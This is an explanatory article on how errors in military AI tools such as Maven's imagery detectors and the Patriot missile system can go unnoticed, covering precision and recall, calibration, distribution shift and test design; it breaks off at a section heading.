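# Testing military AI before deployment, and why its errors can go unnoticed for years

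## How an error in a military AI tool can go unnoticed

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to examine more imagery and text than their staff could by hand. They usually analyse imagery with a detector, a computer-vision model that marks and labels objects such as vehicles or aircraft in images or video. They increasingly process text with a large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, translate, summarise or act on instructions.

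A silent failure is a wrong or missing output that triggers no alarm and looks like normal operation. It is harder to notice than a program that stops, a translation that comes out as gibberish, or a detector that draws a box around a cloud. If a detector misses a missile launcher, for example, the image goes into the archive with thousands of empty ones. If a summary omits the one sentence in a report that mattered, a reader who has only the summary sees no sign that anything is missing.

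A military AI tool can fail for reasons other than a flaw in its model. Staff may give it outdated data, reviewers may check too few of its outputs, or the test that cleared it for use may have measured the wrong thing. Identifying the cause matters because a better model will not correct an old record in a database.

### Detectors and language models in intelligence work

The best-known American programme is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring computer vision into intelligence work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the imagery side in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a wider platform that draws on Maven's detections. The platform's feeds include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, according to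 *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as NGA's director, described how a detector is made. People label the objects in a large body of data, and a model is trained on those labels. The model then processes new data, a step called inference, and produces detections for analysts to use. A typical detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and displays only the candidates above a set threshold. If an object scores just below the threshold, the detector shows the analyst nothing, just as it would for bare ground.

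In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in ‘Year of AI,’ Whitworth Says* (2025), Whitworth said that millions of detections reach the agency each day and that Maven has more than 20,000 active users. For text, Terrill cites officials' figure of about 6 million pages a day on the Maven Smart System, but does not separate language models from other kinds of processing. At two minutes a page, one person can read 240 pages in an eight-hour day, so checking every page would take 25,000 full-time readers, and checking one page in a thousand would take 25.

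Military use of AI is also spreading beyond intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, mentions logistics, force readiness and budget data as newer uses of the Maven Smart System. The report also describes GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to language models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### From developer test to monitoring

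American military systems normally go through a sequence of tests run by different bodies. The contractor tests its product first. Next comes developmental testing, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines as verifying that the system meets its technical specifications and complies with the contract. Operational testing then measures whether the system can accomplish its mission when typical users operate it in the environment where it will be used. A system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing, while one that passes is fielded, meaning it goes to units in the field.

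For a conventional aircraft part, most of the testing is then over, but an AI model may be retrained after deployment. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) describes a cycle in which developers train a model, deploy it, monitor it, and retrain it when its performance in use departs from what they expected. Each retrained version is in effect a new product and needs its own evaluation. Part of that evaluation is a regression test, in which testers rerun a fixed set of cases after every change to the model, its data or its settings.

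Testers also have to keep some data away from developers, because a model can score well on cases used to develop it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) distinguishes four sets of data. Training data are used to build the model, and validation data are used to tune it. Developers and testers share the test data, which are used to evaluate the finished model. Independent test data have no cases in common with the other three sets, and developers never receive them. The manual also requires a plan for monitoring after fielding. It excludes generative AI, including LLMs, until procedures for it mature.

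"Validation" has a second, broader meaning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes it from verification. Verification compares a model and its data with the developer's description and specifications, while validation compares them with the real world for a particular intended use. Validating a whole system means checking that it does its real task in its real setting. For example, a detector could pass verification by meeting a contract's requirement of 90% recall on desert images, but fail validation because it is useless to a unit in Norway.

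All of these tests need ground truth, the independently established facts against which testers score an output. The Department of Defense guidebook uses the term more narrowly, for the labels attached to the training and test data, which can differ from the facts. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, note that human operators typically produce these labels, for example by marking the boundaries of target objects. Suppose 120 launchers stand in a set of test images, the labellers spot 100 of them, and the detector finds 75 of those 100 and none of the others. Scored against the labels, the detector has found 75% of the launchers, although it has really found 62.5%, and no one could detect the difference from the test report. This is a silent failure of the test, so replacing the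 model would not fix it.

In the same paper, Seif and colleagues describe a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video, and they sort its outputs into correct, incorrect and missing coordinates. A heatmap showed that most of the incorrect and missing detections lay near the edges of the frame, which is useful for a developer to know. The researchers could identify the missing detections only because someone had already established where the objects were. Once the system is in the field, nobody labels the new video in advance, so missing detections go unrecorded.

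### Precision, recall and a detector in winter

Two measures describe how well a detector finds things. Precision is the share of the items flagged by the tool that are correct. Recall is the share of the real items that the tool flags, and the rest are misses. In symbols, with TP for correct flags (true positives), FP for false alarms (false positives) and FN for misses (false negatives):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

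recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Someone can measure a tool's precision by checking only the items it flagged, but measuring recall also requires finding the items it missed among all the images it did not flag.

Suppose a detector searches 10,000 images, 100 of which contain one missile launcher each. It flags 150 images, 75 of them correctly, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 75%. In winter, with snow, low sun and white camouflage nets, it searches another 10,000 images, again with 100 launchers. This time it flags 80 images, 40 of them correctly, so its precision is still 50% but its recall has fallen to 40%.

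| | Before winter | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a launcher | 100 | 100 |
| Images flagged | 150 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 75 | 40 |
| False alarms | 75 | 40 |
| Misses | 25 | 60 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 75% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |

Analysts who open only the flagged images find that half the flags are correct, as before. They also find 40 launchers where they used to find 75, and would naturally conclude that the enemy has become less active. Even an analyst who remembers that recall was 75% in testing and scales up accordingly will estimate 53 launchers, when there are still 100.

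The bottom row of the table shows a third measure, accuracy, which is the share of all outputs that are correct, including correctly ignored empty images. A commander can learn almost nothing useful from accuracy when the objects being sought are rare. The detector makes 100 errors in 10,000 images in both seasons, so its accuracy stays at 99%. A broken detector that flagged nothing would also score 99%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 launchers.

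The change between the two seasons is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies call it domain shift. The Department of Defense guidebook uses the term representativeness for the opposite, the extent to which the data have the same distribution and correlations as the intended mission environment. Data cannot cover every condition, particularly rare events and events that have not happened yet, so the National Academies treat it as certain that a deployed model will encounter conditions its training data lacked. It remains uncertain which conditions those will be and whether anyone will be able to tell when the model encounters them.

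In the launcher case, the flags give a hint that the detector was missing launchers. If the enemy had really withdrawn half its launchers and the detector had worked as before, correct flags would have fallen to about 40, but false alarms would have stayed near 75, since they come from the roughly 9,900 images with no launcher. Precision would have dropped to about 35%. Instead, correct flags and false alarms fell together and precision held steady, as one would expect if snow had lowered all of the detector's scores. This is only a hint, because snow may also keep trucks and farm machinery off the roads, and the detector's false alarms came from mistaking these for launchers. To settle the matter, somebody has to open unflagged images, of which about one in 165 now contains a launcher.

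People who check a machine's output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. The Department of Defense guidebook defines the term more broadly, as a tendency to consistently overestimate or underestimate how dependable an automated system is. If analysts before winter accept 25 of the 75 false alarms, they will log 100 launchers. The total will be correct, but a quarter of the locations will be wrong. An analyst who trusts the detector will also assume that an unflagged image contains no launchers.

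A working routine built around the tool's flags cannot reveal what the tool fails to flag. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), Whitworth described a similar worry about threats that he or his analysts might miss.

The two measures also apply to text. When an analyst asks a language model for every report that mentions a certain bridge, precision is the share of the returned reports that mention it, and recall is the share of all reports mentioning the bridge that the model returned. The analyst can read the returned reports and judge their relevance, but doesn't see the ones the model missed.

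### How long an error lasts

A simple model gives an idea of how long such an error can survive. Suppose it occurs r times a month, and each occurrence has a probability p that someone checks it against ground truth. On average it takes 1/p occurrences before one of them meets a check, and at r occurrences a month this takes

expected wait for discovery = 1 / (r × p) months.

If a tool makes ten errors a month and one in 1,000 is checked, the average wait before an error is checked is 1 / (10 × 0.001), or 100 months, which is more than eight years.

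The figure is an average, and individual cases vary widely around it. If errors and checks occur at random, the chance that the error is still undiscovered after t months is approximately e<sup>−rpt</sup>. In this example, that chance is 89% after one year and 55% after five. A unit that has used a tool for a year without finding a fault has therefore learned very little about whether the tool has faults of this kind.

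On average, 1/p errors occur before discovery, whatever the value of r. Here that is 1,000 errors. An error that happens 1,000 times a month reaches that number in one month, while one that happens ten times a month takes 100 months. Infrequent errors therefore last longest, but the average number of bad outputs before discovery depends only on how often people check.

A test before deployment with complete ground truth detects every error that occurs, so p in the formula is 1, and an error that occurs ten times a month turns up in about three days. But if the test set contains no snow, the winter error never occurs, so r is zero and the test will not find it however long it runs. In the field, snow can trigger the error, but there is no ground truth to reveal it. Units can raise p by checking a random sample of unflagged images or by adding cases with known answers (seeded items) to the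 normal workload.

Several assumptions stand behind the 100 months, and most of them make it too short.

- **The check always recognises the error.** If a checker notices it only half the time, because the image is blurred or because of automation bias, the wait doubles to 200 months.
- **One recognised error is enough.** Often it is not. A detector with 75% recall misses a quarter of all launchers on a good day, so a single confirmed miss tells the unit nothing new. If staff need three cases before they suspect a pattern, the expected wait is 300 months.
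- **The error occurs at a constant rate.** An error that appears ten times a month, but only during four months of winter, averages 3.3 a month over the year, and the wait is again about 300 months.
- **Ground truth is available at the moment of the check.** Any delay in obtaining it comes on top.
- **Every occurrence has the same chance of a check.** This is the assumption that fails worst. In the winter example analysts check all 80 flagged images, or 0.8% of the total, which sounds better than one in 1,000. For misses, though, p is zero, and the formula gives no finite wait at all.

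An error can also be discovered sooner than the formula predicts. A catastrophic outcome, unlike a modest one, may prompt an investigation that no routine check would have started, and the effective p for that occurrence is then close to 1.

### Why checks are rare in defence

It does not take much negligence for p to fall to one in 1,000. Suppose that independent evidence later becomes available for one output in ten, that in one in ten of those cases it reaches a person who can also open the original output, and that one such person in ten compares the two. The product is one in 1,000. In civilian life, the people affected by an error often report it. For example, a bank customer whose card stops working calls the bank. The subject of an intelligence report does not report its errors, and several features of military work lower each of the three fractions further.

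Secrecy limits who can make the comparison. According to Seif and colleagues, it restricts sharing in both directions between government and industry. The Pentagon may hold sensitive mission data that would help train a model but that it cannot share, while developers' test evidence is typically proprietary and does not reach the Pentagon. Within government, too, the analyst who handles a detection may lack clearance for the intercepted call or the human source that would refute it.

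Rare events discourage people from checking for errors. In the winter example, an analyst who opens 100 unflagged images at random has a better than even chance of finding no launchers, even though the detector misses more than half of all launchers. After a few fruitless checks like this, the unit will probably assign the analyst to other work. Rarity also leaves testers with few cases where the correct answer is known.

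Users of a military AI tool often learn late, or never, whether its output was correct. A launcher that the detector missed may drive away the same night, and no later image can show that it was there. A strike may destroy the evidence of what stood at a site. In peacetime, perhaps nobody will enter the area to check. An LLM may summarize an intercepted conversation about a plan that the speakers later drop, leaving no event to compare the summary with.

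Unlike weather, an adversary can cause errors in an AI tool deliberately and try to conceal them. The Department of Defense manual defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it fails in its function or gives inaccurate results. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of camouflage that confuses a trained image-recognition model but not human vision. An opponent who discovers that a certain camouflage net defeats the detector has good reason to keep this secret and buy more of the nets. The detector then makes more errors, and the evidence that might expose them becomes harder to get.

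An error can go unnoticed when a tool's output and the facts that contradict it are stored in separate databases. The detection may be in one system, the damage assessment in a second and the report from a human source in a third, with different place names and time formats, so somebody has to match them by hand. The Maven Smart System may help, because a common platform should make comparison easier. According to ExecutiveGov, Stanley credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" separate systems that personnel had used to analyse data. But a common platform also spreads any error in a shared feed to many more users, who may mistake several copies of one wrong record for independent confirmation.

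Staff rotation removes the people who might have noticed a change. If a tour lasts two years and the expected wait for discovery is 100 months, each team has about a 21% chance of discovering the error, and on average about four teams will come and go first. Departing analysts seldom include their suspicions in handover notes. A team that arrives in January did not use the detector before the snow, so it will assume that 40 launchers is the normal count.

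## The Patriot missile system: a clock error in 1991 and a misidentified aircraft in 2003

Errors in military software went unnoticed long before machine learning. Investigators have documented two cases in detail in the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile (a miss), and in 2003 another battery shot down a friendly aircraft (a false alarm). Programmers had written the rules that the Patriot's computer followed, so investigators could trace both errors to particular rules and calculations. In both cases the Army had received evidence of the problem beforehand.

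### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting Dhahran's air base, did not engage the Scud. A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government, to find out why. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

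The Patriot's internal clock counted tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100...), much as one third never ends in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer therefore cut the number short and multiplied by slightly less than 0.1. The shortfall is about 0.000000095, according to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, so the calculated time fell behind by about 0.000000095 seconds with every count. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second:

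3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A third of a second matters when the target flies at about five times the speed of sound. Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. Engineers call this predicted area the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it. It ignored anything outside. As the clock error grew, the gate moved away from the missile, as GAO's figures show:

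| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. If 55 metres was a shift of 20%, the gate was roughly 275 metres long and had by then shifted by two and a half times its length, so the computer was searching the wrong part of the sky.

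The shortened 0.1 only partly explains the failure. To track a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are 0.34 seconds behind, subtracting one from the other removes the error. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why the error remained. When programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them.

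Suppose two pulses came one second apart after the system had been running for 100 hours. With the old conversion for both, the computer would have calculated an interval of 0.999999 seconds. The partial correction made the error much larger, because using the old conversion for the first pulse and the new one for the second would have given an interval of 1.34 seconds.

### The warning from Israel

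Israeli forces found the drift because they recorded how their Patriots performed. The system had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. American units therefore had almost no chance of noticing the drift. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours.

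Officials at the office assumed that few other users ran their systems for eight hours or more at a time, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli data to work out when the Patriot would stop tracking Scuds. The calculation was easy because the shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20. On 21 February the office warned users that very long run times could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Alpha Battery must have begun its final run around then. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

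A crew that knew the limit could have controlled the clock error without the new software by restarting the Patriot regularly. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so restarting every eight hours would have taken Alpha Battery's system offline for at most 18 minutes in 100 hours. It is less certain that a correct clock would have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether the Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

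A long continuous run before deployment would have exposed the error. The Army had designed the Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, so a test within those limits could miss the problem. Testers needed to run the system for longer than any unit was likely to, feed it simulated Scuds and measure the distance between gate and target every hour. An eight-hour run would have looked like a success if they had recorded only whether the Patriot tracked its target, although the gate would already have been 55 metres off. They also needed fast targets, because the shift grows with the target's speed. An aircraft at 1,500 miles an hour produces only 40% of the shift that a Scud does at 3,750. Testers could have avoided the wait by starting the clock at 3.6 million tenths of a second, its value after 100 hours. The Army carried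 out an endurance test only after the deaths at Dhahran.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died. The battery's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. A British board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors, including the computer's classification criteria, the identification equipment and the battery crew's procedures (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

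The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The computer applied its criteria correctly, with no arithmetical mistake like the one at Dhahran, so a test that only compared its behaviour with those criteria would have found no fault.

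Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have prevented the mistake. A ground unit sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. Ground staff had successfully checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times, and the crew, unaware of any fault, had no reason to follow the procedure for an aircraft without working IFF.

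The Patriot battery also had an identification problem. Its Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted alternative that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1.

That left the decision to the battery's crew. The British inquiry estimated that they had about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory of how well the Army had fitted the Patriot to its operators, gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry board believed that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system,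 which encouraged automation bias. It gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing in which officials acknowledged that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied".

The crew also had poor information about the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board said the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the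 computer had misclassified.

### Friendly aircraft in the test scenarios

Army testers had already seen the Patriot misclassify aircraft and missiles in several operational tests. Hawley found that developers had not fully corrected the problem and that crews had not learned of it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes, but never tested whether they could.

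The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 2003 during a period in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The board found the Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to such conditions. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriots: nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. A commander who saw only the system's precision and recall might still have been satisfied. If each engagement counts as a flag, precision was 82%, and recall was 100% because Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended.

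Adding a few ordinary friendly flights to a test would probably not have revealed the danger. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. At that rate, a test with 100 friendly flights has about a 0.5% chance of producing a shootdown, and testers would need about 60,000 flights for a 95% chance. They should stage the difficult cases deliberately. For example, friendly aircraft could descend towards the battery with their IFF switched off while a real crew with poor communications decides whether to fire. The test should also include real missiles, or crews could pass by never firing. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece, calls for similar tests of AI targeting systems, with allied and captured vehicles, degraded sensors and lost communications.

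The Tornado's hidden IFF fault calls for a separate test. Engineers would cut the power to the equipment in every way they can and check each time that a warning appears in the cockpit. After the accident, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended a warning for every type of IFF failure. He also wanted every aircraft to exchange a test signal with a control authority after take-off.

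Even when testing reveals a fault, it may not be fixed. The Army later tested new Patriot software that it had developed partly in response to the 2003 losses. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The problems with operators' performance and training were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

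### Development practice or complexity

Ding's *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024) argues that the way armed forces buy and develop software helps explain such accidents. Military contractors typically use a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements first, then design, build, test and deliver the system in that order. Soldiers try the product only near the end, when changing its basic design is difficult and expensive. Developers may therefore never learn how units will use it, and may leave known hazards in place. Ding attributes the Dhahran failure to this distance between developers and users. The specialists who knew about the clock error did not expect crews to run a Patriot for so long. He also notes that pilots had feared flying near Patriots before the 2003 losses, because the radars so often locked on to friendly aircraft.

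Supporters of normal accidents theory argue that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to intervene, so they doubt that a better process can prevent all such failures. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, has applied this view to the Patriot losses of 2003. The Tornado's crew died because of a combination of a hidden electrical fault, missing codes, delayed communications equipment and a return route planned without regard to the Patriots' positions. Ding accepts that the theory fits the F/A-18 loss best, because Patriot radars operating close together had created false missile tracks that would have been hard to predict. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, also stresses interactions between parts that may each be working properly. But, following the safety engineer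 Nancy Leveson, he argues that good design can prevent such accidents.

A third group of scholars emphasises experienced operators and organisations that learn from their mistakes. Ding replies that even a more experienced Patriot crew would have had too little time and information to reduce the risk substantially. But the British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which counts against his argument.

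Ding's argument is most convincing on the misclassification problem, which the Army knew about from its own tests and left largely uncorrected. It explains the Dhahran failure less well. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the 1991 Gulf War, using information from crews in the field, which resembles the rapid, user-led development that Ding recommends. If Skeel is right, one of those changes made the clock error dangerous.

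Ding's positive example is Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, which repaired a flight-planning tool within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He acknowledges that this was a single mission. He also examines no system that ran safely after contractors built it by the waterfall process, so his cases cannot show how much the process adds to the risk. Frequent updates are also risky unless developers run regression tests after each one. In the Patriot's case, a test with the clock already at 100 hours would have shown the system calculating a one-second interval as 1.34 seconds.

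## Imagery detectors that fail in new conditions: the US Air Force experiment and Maven

Programmers wrote the Patriot's rules, whereas a modern detector gets its rules from training. An algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of images. Even the developers find it hard to say what rules those numbers amount to, so testers have to give the detector images and score the results. In an experiment that the US Air Force disclosed in 2021, and repeatedly in the early years of Maven, detectors did much worse on images from a new viewpoint or a new part of the world.

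### The Air Force experiment

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior officer on the Air Force's intelligence staff, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program had performed well in ideal conditions, but Simpson said it was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

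These are round numbers from a talk. Simpson did not say how many images were used, and "accurate" could mean precision, recall or the share of missiles with the right label. Press reports differ on the target, which was a surface-to-air missile according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so testers cannot tell from the result which change caused the drop in accuracy. The change from one missile to several might have been enough. Suppose every training image contained one missile, so the program learned to mark only one per image, and every new image contained four. The program could then find a missile in every image, unaffected by the new angle or sensor, and still score 25%. To separate the causes, testers would need images for all eight combinations of old or new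 sensor, old or new angle, and one or several missiles. If accuracy dropped whenever the angle changed and not otherwise, developers would know to collect more overhead images.

Analysts in the field would have had only the program's output, without the testers' ground truth to check it against, and the high confidence scores would have reassured them. The detector's scores fell in winter, but the Air Force program gave high scores to its wrong answers, so a stricter threshold would probably have removed few of them.

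### Confidence and calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks 100 objects with 90% confidence, about 90 of the marks should be correct. On Simpson's figures, an analyst who expected ten errors in 100 marks would have faced 75.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a detector's N outputs into groups by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%. For each group m they take the number of outputs (n<sub>m</sub>), the share that are correct (acc<sub>m</sub>) and the average confidence (conf<sub>m</sub>). They then average the gaps between the last two, giving larger groups more weight:

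ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |acc<sub>m</sub> − conf<sub>m</sub>|

Here is an example with 1,000 detections:

| Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 93% | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 75% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 55% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The ECE is 0.042, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by about four percentage points on average. If the Air Force program's confidence was near 90% for every output, its ECE on the new images was about 0.65.

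A detector can have a low ECE and still perform badly. If only a quarter of its detections are correct and it gives each one a confidence of 25%, its ECE is zero, though analysts would at least know to check every detection. ECE also leaves out misses, because a launcher that the detector never marked has no confidence score. The detector in the winter example could have been perfectly calibrated and still missed 60 of every 100 launchers.

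Like accuracy, calibration holds only for the kind of data used to measure it. Developers can recalibrate a model by comparing its scores with the correct answers on labelled images and adjusting the scores to fit. For overhead views, they need labelled overhead images, which the Air Force program lacked in the first place. Recalibration also changes only the scores, so the detector finds no more missiles than before.

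### Maven in Somalia, the Philippines and Ukraine

Most of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a book on the project in 2026. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. So when several outlets give similar figures, they are usually repeating Manson's work rather than confirming it independently.

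Maven's first detectors were deployed in Somalia in 2017 to find objects in drone video. They examined each frame separately, so the box around an object flickered as the model recognised it in one frame and missed it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recalled that the detectors also marked so much that analysts soon stopped using them. According to Kraus, more than half of the detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions clouds labelled as flying school buses in Somalia and, a year later in Afghanistan, trees labelled as people.

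Anyone watching the video can see errors like these, such as a cloud labeled as a bus. The detectors in Somalia also exposed a human error that had gone unnoticed. During a live raid, one of them marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Misses became the bigger problem when Maven moved to new terrain. According to the same review, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines was 30% or lower.

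In Ukraine in 2022, the detectors' scores fell to between 10% and 30%. They could not recognise objects in snow. They also missed tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans gathered more satellite images and asked Microsoft and Amazon for better models, sometimes overnight. They trained the new models on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the scores began to recover.

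The failure was probably also easy to notice because analysts knew the column of tanks was there and could see that the detector had marked nothing. If a detector missed a single launcher in a wood, analysts who didn't already know the launcher was there would have no such sign of the error.

### Maven against human analysts in 2024

The best-known figures come from Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024). People in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven at its base in North Carolina, correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's rate could fall to 30% when the image contained snow or cloud, or when it searched for a new type of object.

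Later accounts of these figures vary. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* applies the 60% and 84% to objects in general. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) also cites Bloomberg, but links the fall below 30% to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. The snow and cloud version fits better with Manson's statement that much of the training imagery came from the Middle East.

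None of these accounts gives the number of images or the false alarm rate, or makes clear whether people and software examined the same pictures. The figure for human performance is still valuable because, according to The Wire China, the Maven team had no human baseline for years. Without one, nobody could tell whether 60% was better or worse than the existing practice.

Maven's supporters reply that a comparison on single images leaves out the main benefit, which is that software can search far more images. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly over an area, and analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the imagery. If they spot 84% of the tanks in that tenth, they find about eight. A detector that examines all the imagery finds 60, or 30 in snow, which is still more than three times as many as the analysts find.

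This argument depends on the number of false alarms. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, 400 square kilometres would produce 4,000 false alarms. Dismissing them at ten seconds each would take one person about 11 hours, and the 60 real tanks would make up 1.5% of the flags. Analysts can filter the list by confidence, provided the detector's calibration holds in Ukraine.

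The figures from 2022 and 2024 describe models that developers have since changed. Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in the first ten months of its use for Ukraine. No newer overall accuracy figure for Maven's detectors appears to be public.

More recent numbers mostly measure speed and staffing. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. A detector with poor recall could still contribute to both results, because neither counts the targets it missed.

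The little that is known about accuracy in 2025 and 2026 concerns ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 the Maven team showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a detector that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can interrupt tracking. The claim that computer vision is mature and only its adoption lags is hard to judge without accuracy figures for conditions like these.

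### Background, shadow and season

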